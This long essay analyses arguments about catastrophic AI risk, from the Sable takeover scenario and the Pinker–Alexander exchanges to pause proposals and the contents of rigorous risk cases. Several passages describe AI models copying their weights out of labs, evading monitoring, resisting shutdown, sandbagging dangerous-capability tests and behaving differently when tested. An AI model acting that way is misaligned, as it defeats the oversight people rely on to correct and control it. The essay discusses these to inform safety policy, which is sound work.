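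How much the route matters depends on what one means to do about the danger. A forecast of disaster is enough if the aim is to avoid building superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky and Soares want to do this through an international treaty that would shut down any research that could lead to it. But if development can't be stopped, people need to know how the disaster could happen so they can try to prevent it. Kraus reads Sable's story this way, as a list of points at which the AI could be stopped. Developers could become alarmed when a model starts thinking in a language that nobody can interpret, and they could guard its weights better. Biological laboratories could tighten their security.

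### What follows from not knowing

Cowen drew the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of foreseeing the moves. He wrote in 2023 that nobody had foreseen what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that extinction through AI was a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine. He thought we should "take the plunge". Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog). He described the fallacy as reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would know what to expect, but hardly anyone would conclude that it must be harmless.

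Alexander then considered three stronger versions of Cowen's case and objected to each. The first is that things so rarely wipe out humanity that one needs strong evidence to expect it. Alexander replied that the rate depends on what one counts. A hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. But a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution and, by his account, wiped it out each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. The second version is that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so deserves a probability of 1%, but anyone can lower that figure by splitting the harmless outcomes into finer ones. The third is that one should assume nothing will go wrong until someone proves otherwise. Alexander's counterexample was the new coronavirus in Wuhan. Doctors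 said there was no evidence that it spread between people, but it was already doing so, and nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't support Cowen's optimism, but it doesn't support alarm either. He is wrong that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. By that rule, a person who knows nothing about AI would give 50% to extinction, 50% to a golden age and 50% to nothing much changing, although at most one of these can happen. He had just criticised estimates that depend on how one divides up the outcomes. His own figure for extinction, 33% at the time, came from thinking about the question for a long time, not from this rule, so readers have to judge that thinking directly.

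None of his three versions addresses Cowen's other argument that destruction is easier to describe than survival, so people who keep reasoning about the future from scratch will talk themselves into pessimism. They could have that bias whether the true risk was high or low, so it is a reason to distrust an argument that merely feels compelling, but not a reason to think the risk is small.

A reader of the forum thread *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* gave a different reply to Cowen's demand for a formal model. Cowen had pointed to epidemics and climate change, for which scientists have many models that they test against data. The reader imagined someone ten million years ago wanting such a model of the threat that chimpanzees' descendants might pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could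 have crushed a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The observer would have had to speculate that the chimpanzees' descendants might one day invent weapons, and the reader doubted that Cowen would count this as a model.

The example shows that a danger can be real before anyone can model it. But the reader chose the two animals already knowing how things turned out. An observer who worried about every clever animal of the period would have been wrong about nearly all of them. He would have needed some way to tell the apes from the rest, such as watching for tool use or longer-range planning. People who worry about AI are better placed than he was, because they can measure these abilities in the systems themselves.

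### Putting weight on the premises

The chess player can be sure of her forecast because people and programs have already played a great many games, and chess ratings summarise the results. Under the usual system, Elo, a player rated D points above her opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Anyone can calculate this without knowing the moves, but only because the ratings come from earlier games. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence from which to estimate D.

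In chess, both sides also start with the same pieces. A club player will beat Stockfish if it starts with few enough of them. An AI that starts without money, laboratories or soldiers has a handicap of unknown size, and the premise about means amounts to a claim that the AI can overcome it. The cavalry comparison is little help here, since modern soldiers would beat those of 1825 because they have two more centuries of industry behind them, not because they are cleverer. However, the AI's handicap could shrink without any cunning on its part, because businesses are already building agents that act on their own.

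So anyone making this argument has to defend its three premises rather than a specific route. If a reader gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the conclusion gets 51%. At 50% each, it gets 12.5%. Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. To reach that figure by this argument alone, a person would have to be about 99.8% sure of each premise.

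Pinker had objected to this kind of reasoning in remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He complained that people who fear extinction start from a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another, and Cowen said his own view was not far off. Each added claim lowers the probability of the general argument, as it does for the scenarios.

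Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, whose defects often appear only after launch; to running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can outpace its operators; and to computer security, where attackers look for the one odd case the defence missed. Kraus replies that analogies can support either side, since nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far been fairly harmless chat assistants.

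He also thinks AI systems might help solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system able to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system clever enough to be useful and well behaved enough not to kill anyone. Researchers could now test how well people judge solutions by planting known flaws in a set of safety proposals and counting how many of them human reviewers catch.

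To succeed, a misaligned superintelligence might have to overcome billions of people and billions of other AI agents, some of them cheap models that read its memory and emails for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to side with each other, because they think people won't know how to keep any of them loyal. So their premise about means depends on their premise about goals. If developers can align ordinary agents even moderately well, the superintelligence has far more opponents.

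The Sable scenario assumes that developers do no real safety testing beforehand, that there are no meaningful AI regulations, and that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic in December 2025. The reaction to the Hugging Face breach in 2026 supports his view that people would notice, but it is still unclear whether they would do enough in time.

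### Predicting the opening without the endgame

A chess player who can't predict Stockfish's exact moves can still predict that it will usually protect its queen, because a queen is useful in nearly every plan for winning. Writers on AI safety call the general version of this idea instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, gaining access to computers and stopping people from changing the agents' goals.

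Instrumental convergence makes the early part of the argument fairly specific, even when the final steps are left unspecified. It implies that as systems get better at pursuing goals, they will more often evade monitoring, copy themselves or resist being shut down when this helps them finish a task, even if nobody trained them to do so. Researchers can look for this behaviour in existing models. Several of Sable's first moves are of this kind, and engineers can test whether a model is able to steal its own weights without knowing anything about microscopic factories.

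A threat model could therefore cover only the actor, its first few acts and the defences it would meet. It might end once a very capable system is running copies that nobody can find, because no one can predict what the system will do after that. It would still have to include a reason why people couldn't recover from that position, perhaps with an estimate of how long it would take to find the copies and what they could do in the meantime. But a government would know what to guard, and a pause could begin when tests showed that a system was close to escaping. The chess argument by itself doesn't provide a trigger for a pause, because it concerns an opponent that is already far stronger.

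### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about the danger from AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and put his arguments in writing instead. He stood by his view that most stories of doom are preposterous. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses human bodies as raw material.

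Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity, and Alexander responded with evidence. Around 2022, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that later models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 easily got the answer right. Alexander also cited research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering, and similar findings in rats and primates. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper arguing that no machine can be bigger than a person, since everything is big in some ways and small in others. A cruise ship is plainly bigger than a human, even though size has several dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but only a few inches tall.

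Alexander has the stronger argument on this point, and Pinker has conceded some of it. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter, he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become. But his claim that any mind can learn about the world only by observation and experiment doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence working on biochemistry would run simulations, get more out of existing data, design its technology to work despite the remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately better than humans. The answer probably differs by weapon, and biologists and engineers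 are better placed to give it than Pinker or Alexander.

Pinker also thinks that stories like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and assume that an AI would madly pursue a single goal. In an earlier exchange with Aaronson, he had mocked the idea of a tool that develops an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum objected that he seemed not to know about instrumental convergence. That concept answers his point about domination, since a system can seek power because it is useful for a goal, just as Stockfish takes a queen because that helps it win, but it doesn't answer his point about the single goal. Developers train their systems on many tasks and correct them during training, so a system may acquire a mixture of aims, some of which restrain the others. Nobody yet knows whether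 that restraint would last in a much more capable system.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and hadn't expected companies to release products so recklessly. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, remarks that both consider the machine dangerous and would regulate it without banning it. But Pinker's remedy assumes that engineers can learn from their failures, as they do with bridges and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is impossible with any system that could kill everyone. They compare relying on tests of weaker AIs to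 expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

Pinker's rejoinder in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026) opens with the germ attack that ends AI 2027. Alexander co-wrote that scenario, so it is fair to hold him to it. But a reader could find the ending absurd and still think that a superintelligence would win some other way. Pinker adds that Alexander and his co-authors gave 2027, then about six weeks off, as the most likely year, though the passage he quotes dates the killing to mid-2030.

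Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Alexander had already answered this objection in Astral Codex Ten, where he complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, so Cowen didn't have to defend either figure. A number at least gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Pinker points out that Alexander's odds are higher than those of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. But people who bet on Rubio can study past nominations and will learn in 2028 whether they were right. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so people can check Alexander's judgement only on his predictions for the years before it, such as his prediction that later models would manage the trophies.

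## The case for a pause that lasts until the risks are specified

Most of the people asked for a threat model so far have been campaigners, authors and individual researchers. Some supporters of a pause think the developers should be writing the threat models, and that they won't do it properly until they have to. Their argument goes like this:

1. Developers know more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how those systems fail.
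2. While the law lets developers build by default, they gain little from writing down how a system could cause a catastrophe, and they may lose a good deal.
3. If they could continue only with an acceptable written case, they would gain a great deal from writing one.
4. Therefore governments should stop frontier work until the cases exist.

The claim about knowledge holds best for the early steps of a pathway. For example, Anthropic explained in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and it published internal figures, including that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anyone estimating how soon AI research could run itself would want numbers like these, and only the developers have them. But developers have no such advantage in knowing how an epidemic spreads or how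 an army protects its command systems, so a case they wrote alone would probably lack detail on the later steps.

The claim about incentives also has some support. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett expected developers to be reluctant to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, because publication would expose them to public scrutiny and unpredictable bad press. Publishing an account of how AI could cause mass death would presumably be worse for a company than publishing a bad test score. Anthropic did publish its figures without being legally required to, but a company that publishes voluntarily can also choose what to leave out.

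If governments wait for strong evidence before they regulate, companies have a reason not to collect it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call evidence irreplaceable in making policy but warn that too high a standard of evidence for regulation can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks.

However, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Developers would have a reason to write the case because their permission depended on it, and a government can impose that condition without halting anything today. It could let current work continue and refuse permission for the next, larger training run until the developer submits its case. A company that had its case ready would never have to stop. Justifying an immediate halt requires a further claim about the risk, that the current runs are too dangerous to finish without a case.

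Besides a specified risk, most supporters also want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer can hardly write one without listing the ways the system could do harm, so it would have to produce threat models along the way. But the developer might describe a pathway to harm in full and then find that it can't block it, in which case the system would be unsafe to build even though the risk had been specified.

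### Stopping until developers show safety

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty that bans training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless "their safety can be guaranteed". A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency, similar to the one for atomic energy, would approve large training runs and deployments. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in images, would be exempt. The leading companies passed GPT-4's level long ago, so today the rule would stop all frontier training. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI would never allow frontier training to resume.

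In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, a campaigner argued that others currently have to prove that advanced AI is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that their products are safe. A critic replied that societies have almost never required this. They have usually let inventors go ahead and added controls after seeing the damage, as with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even the US Food and Drug Administration has required proof that drugs are safe only since 1938.

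The history is right, but those are odd examples, because many people were harmed before the controls came. Waiting for damage is tolerable only if a society can survive it and then correct the mistake. Other participants pointed out that builders and toymakers already have to show their products are safe. The critic answered that those rules rest on decades of experience with the products, and nobody has such experience with systems more capable than today's.

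One participant suggested dividing the burden of proof. People who worry about AI should first have to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, which the participant thought they had already done. Each manufacturer should then have to show that its own system is safe. The critic found this sensible but thought it was an argument against a general pause, because a pause requires developers to prove that AI in the abstract can be safe, while an "FDA for new AIs" would review one system at a time. A supporter of the pause replied that governments don't negotiate a separate treaty for each model of nuclear weapon, and that under any workable pause a developer could still submit its own system for approval. On that reading, a ban with exceptions is much the same as a licensing scheme, since under either one a developer may not train a new frontier model until a reviewer accepts its case.

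Drug approval is the most familiar scheme of this kind. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* notes that review before sale makes the manufacturer prove a product is safe. Without it, the public or an enforcement agency would have to find the harm, often too late to put it right. The FDA can also adjust what counts as proof by choosing the end points, the outcomes a trial must measure. This is useful to anyone who wants risks specified, because the company has to do the work without choosing which questions it answers.

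The comparison is weaker in other respects. A drug company tests a substance for a stated illness, on a few volunteers at first, so an unexpected side effect harms a limited number of people. A general AI model has no single use to test it for, and if the danger is loss of control, it could begin during training or testing, before there is a finished model to approve. A rule that applied only to sales would come too late to prevent that, which is why PauseAI wants training runs to require approval as well.

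The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that requiring models to be "proven safe" is less comforting than it sounds, because it leaves open what safety means, who defines it and how long the proof takes. It adds that delay also causes deaths, for instance by slowing diagnosis and drug discovery. Nobody can weigh those deaths against an unstated risk, so the objection gives regulators another reason to ask for a written case, though it is also a reason not to ask for an endless one.

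### Stopping when a model fails a test

A conditional pause leaves development running until somebody observes a stated warning sign. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a scheme of this kind with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
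2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and puts controls around its use. Outsiders may help, and a third party should probably oversee the work.
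5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

A developer following this scheme would specify much of the risk in the fourth step, when it already has the dangerous model. But someone has to specify part of it earlier, because a test for a dangerous capability requires some idea of how that capability leads to harm. Alaga and Schuett left others to set the thresholds. They wanted a very high bar because a pause is so intrusive, but they also wanted a test that would miss no dangerous model. They described the right balance between these conflicting aims as an open question.

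They set out four ways to run the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it:

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who lifts the pause | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers have to suffice | Each developer for itself | One developer that ignores it may be enough to cause severe harm |
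| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, who can claim contractual penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not want to give one body so much power |
| Pausing required by law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

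Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least. They thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility, and they eventually wanted a legal requirement. They acknowledged having only plausible reasoning, and no empirical evidence, for the scheme's benefits. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Some of that agreement is probably due to the word "sufficiently", because each expert could supply a different threshold.

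In the 2023 debate, another participant gave several reasons to prefer a conditional pause to a blanket one. Researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause came, and people would have practice handling them. The pause would also have wider support, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system and because no company would have to give up what it was already doing. Governments might be willing to extend the pause as clearer evidence of danger appeared. The participant's example of a trigger was a model that could do 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability.

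Critics answered that the tests might trigger a pause too late. A model could copy itself out of the laboratory during training or testing, or deliberately do badly on the tests. Even if the leading developer stopped in time, better algorithms might soon let another developer reach the same level with much less computing power. The defender of conditional pauses proposed a safety margin and continued monitoring, with controls that tighten as algorithms improve. One critic then asked how anyone could be sure that tests with a proper margin wouldn't already have triggered a pause.

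Blanket pauses face the same hard question. "More powerful than GPT-4" is also a trigger, set very low because its supporters want a large safety margin. The two camps disagree about how far short of the danger to stop. To settle that, they need an estimate of how quickly a model could go from failing the test to causing the harm, which a threat model would have to supply.

Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would trigger a pause when AI safety institutes, which assess advanced models, judge the risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable. An earlier piece, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, presents this as a response to people who find PauseAI's immediate halt politically unpalatable. Relying on the institutes' judgement lets the treaty cover dangers that no test designer has foreseen. But unless the institutes publish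 their criteria in advance, developers won't know which risks they have to rule out, and critics can't tell whether the institutes should already have triggered a pause.

### Promises made in advance

A company can also set its own condition beforehand. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, development or deployment must stop until mitigations Y are in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily. The risks it names include the spread of cyberattack capabilities and the development of chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six future capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

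Suppose that X is the ability to guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon, and that Y is a set of filters that stop the model from answering, plus security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model. Together, X and Y include an actor, a capability and two defences, which make up a good part of a threat model, even though they leave out how the beginner would get the materials and how many people would die. The company also has less money at stake when it chooses the condition, because it makes the promise before it has a valuable new model to sell.

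The company still chooses X, however, and it may pick one that it doesn't expect to reach for years, or reinterpret X once a model gets close. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* turns this worry into an argument for stopping now. It imagines the conditions for stopping that people would have written in 2020, such as an AI showing what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretending to be aligned. It argues that AI models have since met, or nearly met, all of these conditions, and concludes that companies should pause because nobody knows which mitigations would be adequate.

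This argument is awkward for anyone who changes the threshold after each new warning sign. But people writing in 2020 knew less about these systems than people do now, and might have chosen poor warning signs. A model that misleads a tester in a contrived exercise could match the wording of a warning sign without being able to hurt anybody. A better commitment would also state how often the behaviour must occur, under what conditions, and what the model must be able to do with it. Without such details, two people can read the same test result and disagree about whether the commitment has been triggered.

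### What would lift the pause

In its June post, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It added that several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would accomplish much less. It expected that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

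A commentary from the National University of Singapore objected that Anthropic had listed these requirements and then met none of them. Its questions were what alignment research must achieve before work can resume, how well people would need to understand what happens inside the models, and who would verify the arrangements. It argued that a pause without exit criteria is only a deferral. The criticism is fair, although Anthropic was asking for the option to pause and had promised research on how to create that option.

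Anthropic also described part of a danger in a way that suggests an exit criterion. It wrote that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. A pause aimed at this danger might end once outside testers had studied several generations of small models, each helping to train the next, and shown that misbehaviour became rarer and that they could still explain it. This might be the wrong test, but researchers could debate it, which they can't do with a condition like "when it is safe". Anthropic conceded that it may not be possible to build the tools needed to tell whether the problem is getting better or worse.

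PauseAI is the group most explicit about when a pause should end, but its conditions vary. Its proposal asks for a guarantee of safety. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* says development may resume once there is a good enough consensus that people know how to build aligned AI, however powerful, and have arrangements for doing so carefully and democratically. The same page also says that work should resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible". These conditions differ because experts can reach a consensus without a proof, and a proof about an algorithm wouldn't show that it was controlled democratically. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a global moratorium partly modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It also points to a related plan with a softer condition, under which the restrictions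 last until experts and policymakers are confident of safety.

This makes it hard to answer Aaronson's question of how anyone would know it was safe to resume, and if resuming requires proof, the pause may never end. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible* doubted that the alignment problem has a well-defined end point, and thought that anyone arguing for a pause should therefore state the conditions for resuming.

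Testing is unlikely to guarantee that a system is safe. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, showing that it fails catastrophically less than once in a million uses would require about three million trials that resemble real use, with no catastrophic failures. Even that result wouldn't reduce the risk to zero, and a model that can detect that it is being tested might behave differently in real use.

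PauseAI accepts that its pause could be permanent. That is consistent if every more powerful system is too dangerous, but a standard that even a safe system could not pass would not show which systems are dangerous. Supporters can avoid this problem by asking for an acceptable level of risk instead of proof, and for permission to take one step at a time. A developer would then have to defend its next model at its intended size and use, but not settle the safety of every later system. If the aim is only to get the risks specified, the condition can be weaker still, and the pause could end when independent reviewers confirm that they can check each step of the written case. Whether the risk it describes is acceptable would be a separate decision, which might well be to stay stopped.

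### Cases written to pass

To get its case approved, a developer may choose easy tests, dwell on the risks it has already dealt with, or train the model to do well on the tests without making it safer. In the 2023 debate, the defender of conditional pauses feared that strong public pressure would have a similar effect inside companies, where compliance and publicity staff might replace the people doing difficult safety work.

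Environmental law in the United States shows how requiring written cases can cause delay. Agencies must assess the possible effects of certain construction projects in advance. The campaigner in the same debate cited estimates that these assessments cost government agencies about $1 billion a year and take a federal body 3.4 years on average, and welcomed the prospect of similar delays for AI. The quality of the documents matters a great deal for learning the risks, but someone who mainly wants delay has little reason to care about it.

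The best reply is to take some of the writing and all of the judging away from the developer. A regulator can choose the questions, as drug regulators choose end points, and pay a separate team to look for pathways the developer left out. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping test questions private, withholding some details of the method, and running long tests in which people vary what they ask. They also want auditors to confirm that the model on sale is the one they tested, because the version of GPT-4 that outside auditors examined differed from the one OpenAI released. These measures make the process harder to game. Still, the auditors can test only for dangers somebody has thought of, and they depend on the developer for access.

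Under a conditional pause, a developer also has a motive not to find the dangerous capability, since finding it stops the work. Its rivals may want the capability to be found. Alaga and Schuett note that companies could trigger pauses dishonestly, with leading companies trying to protect their position and trailing ones trying to catch up. Giving outsiders control of the tests helps with these problems, so the argument from incentives, which began with what developers know, also depends on testers who don't work for them.

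### Learning from systems that nobody may build

The most serious objection is that people may need the forbidden systems to find out what is dangerous about them. Anthropic reported an experiment that gives evidence for and against this objection. In April 2026 it asked a group of Claude-powered agents to work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in alignment research. The score measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. So existing models can do useful safety research during a pause, at least when people choose the problem and write the scoring rules, as they did here. But the result did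 not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, which suggests that researchers will miss some things if they can study only small systems.

PauseAI replies that its proposed agency could approve certain training runs, so that people could learn from bigger systems if they can assure those systems' safety. As worded, this is close to circular, because developers would have to assure a system's safety before using it to learn how to make such systems safe. The proposal makes more sense if training a model has to meet a lower safety standard than releasing it. The agency might then allow a run slightly larger than the last, on isolated computers, with outside observers and no customers, even though nobody could yet justify releasing the model.

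Alaga and Schuett's proposal also needs an exemption for some training. They would stop a developer from fine-tuning (further training) a model that has failed its tests, yet they list fine-tuning among the ways to make that model safer during the pause. They see safety research on real models that pose real dangers as one of the main benefits of pausing, so they clearly intend some training to continue.

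Exempt research carries its own risk. Some tests try to draw out dangerous behaviour, much as some experiments make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Safety research can also make models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. Alaga and Schuett would limit the data and computing power available to exempt projects and cap how much more capable a model may become in the process. Under such a cap, researchers could specify the dangers that appear in existing models and slightly beyond them. They would have to infer any danger that appears only in much larger systems, and the agency would have to decide whether to raise the cap before anyone had observed that danger.

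## What a rigorous catastrophic-risk case must contain

To decide whether to raise such a cap, the agency would need a risk case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system or course of action poses a stated risk. People who warn about AI have written few of these, a complaint Chin (2025) also makes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors and aircraft step by step for decades, and several research groups have recently tried to adapt these methods to AI.

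No standard settles what an AI risk case has to contain. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no agreement on what that is. The following list is therefore a synthesis of what researchers in the field ask for:

1. Harm: what happens, to whom, on what scale and within what period.
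2. Actor or source: who or what sets events going, such as a criminal group, a careless operator or the AI system itself.
3. System and access: which model it is, who can use it, and which tools and permissions it has.
4. Capability: what the system must be able to do, and how reliably.
5. Steps: the ordered events that lead from that capability to the harm.
6. Defences: what stands in the way at each step, and how often it fails.
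7. Baseline: how likely the harm is without AI.
8. Probability: a range, and whether it comes from records, tests or somebody's judgement.
9. Test: the observation that would raise or lower the estimate.
10. Safeguards: how much each one would reduce the risk, and at which step.
11. Threshold: the level of risk at which somebody has to act, and who that is.

A catastrophic-risk case needs to quantify the harm it predicts, because thresholds for "catastrophic" differ widely. Chin uses the word for harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order. California's law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An event could therefore meet California's threshold with tens of thousands of times fewer deaths than Chin's.

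AI can cause harm without an attacker. Chin prefers "risk modelling" to "threat modelling" because the older term suggests that somebody is making a threat, and some AI risks involve no such person. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls for assessors to consider both competence, where a system may succeed at something nobody wants, and incompetence, where it may fail at something people rely on. Khlaaf's fear of unreliable AI in nuclear command is an example of incompetence that a search for malicious actors alone would miss.

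Access can matter as much as ability. A model that writes excellent malware but only answers typed questions needs a person to carry out the attack, while the same model running as an agent with a hospital administrator's password may not. A high score on a hacking test is therefore only one part of the case. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk.

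A case should explain where its probability estimate comes from. A 5% estimate based on a thousand incident reports deserves more trust than one based on an engineer's hunch, and readers can't tell which they have been given unless the case states the source. Wisakanto and colleagues would have assessors record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, their likely biases, and how much the estimate changes when a critical assumption changes.

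Aviation has an unusually clear risk threshold, and nobody has agreed on a comparable one for AI. The US regulator requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, one aircraft flying continuously would suffer such a failure about once in 114,000 years.

### Risk cases and safety cases

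A safety case is harder to complete than a risk case because it must cover every serious route to harm. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of some disaster is 1%. Someone who shows that a single route has a 2% chance of causing it has made the risk case, even if they ignore every other route. A developer who wants to show that the chance is below 1% has to limit the combined risk from all routes, including those nobody has thought of.

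Safety cases can also have hidden flaws. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may choose a narrow context because a small claim is easier to defend, and so leave out how people will really use the system. One false claim about what the model can't do may undermine the whole argument. People making risk cases face the opposite temptation, to pick a frightening route to catastrophe and overestimate the probability of each step.

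A developer's failure to show that a system is safe doesn't prove that it is dangerous, nor does a faulty step in a campaigner's threat model prove that it is safe. Much of the dispute over pausing is about who should have to make which case. Cowen and Marcus want a risk case from the people who are worried, while PauseAI wants a safety case from the developers.

A risk model and a safety case can share material. Murray and colleagues note that a risk model follows events in the order they would happen, while a safety case follows the order of an argument. A developer could cite the risk model in its safety case as evidence that it had found and estimated the main hazards.

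### A hospital network, with invented numbers

For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues build their estimate from the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They separate the first two because AI might draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

A hospital network might suffer 20 attacks a year without AI. If 2% of them succeed and each success costs $200 million, the expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × $200 million, or $80 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 30 and the success rate to 5%, the expected loss rises to $300 million. AI has then added $220 million, but a reader who isn't given the baseline might blame AI for the full $300 million.

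The extra attacks would have added $40 million at the old success rate. The higher success rate would have added $120 million with the old number of attacks. The remaining $60 million arises because the extra attacks also succeed more often. A test of the model's hacking skill might help to estimate the success rate, but it would be of little use for estimating how many criminals will attack.

Nobody would know the 5% success rate exactly. If plausible values run from 2% to 10%, the added loss runs from $40 million to $520 million. At 2%, AI doesn't make any single attack more likely to succeed, and the whole increase comes from more attacks. Suppose a regulator has promised to suspend sales of any model that adds more than $250 million a year. The central estimate is under the limit, but the upper estimate is more than twice the limit. The added loss reaches the limit at a success rate of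 5.5%, and experts probably couldn't reliably tell 5% from 5.5%. The rule therefore has to state in advance whether the central or the upper estimate counts.

Splitting an attack into steps shows where to intervene. For example, attackers might have to get into a network, spread through it and destroy the backups. The probability given for each step assumes that the earlier steps have worked.

| | Get in | Spread | Destroy backups | Whole attack |
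|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40% | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| With AI | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% |

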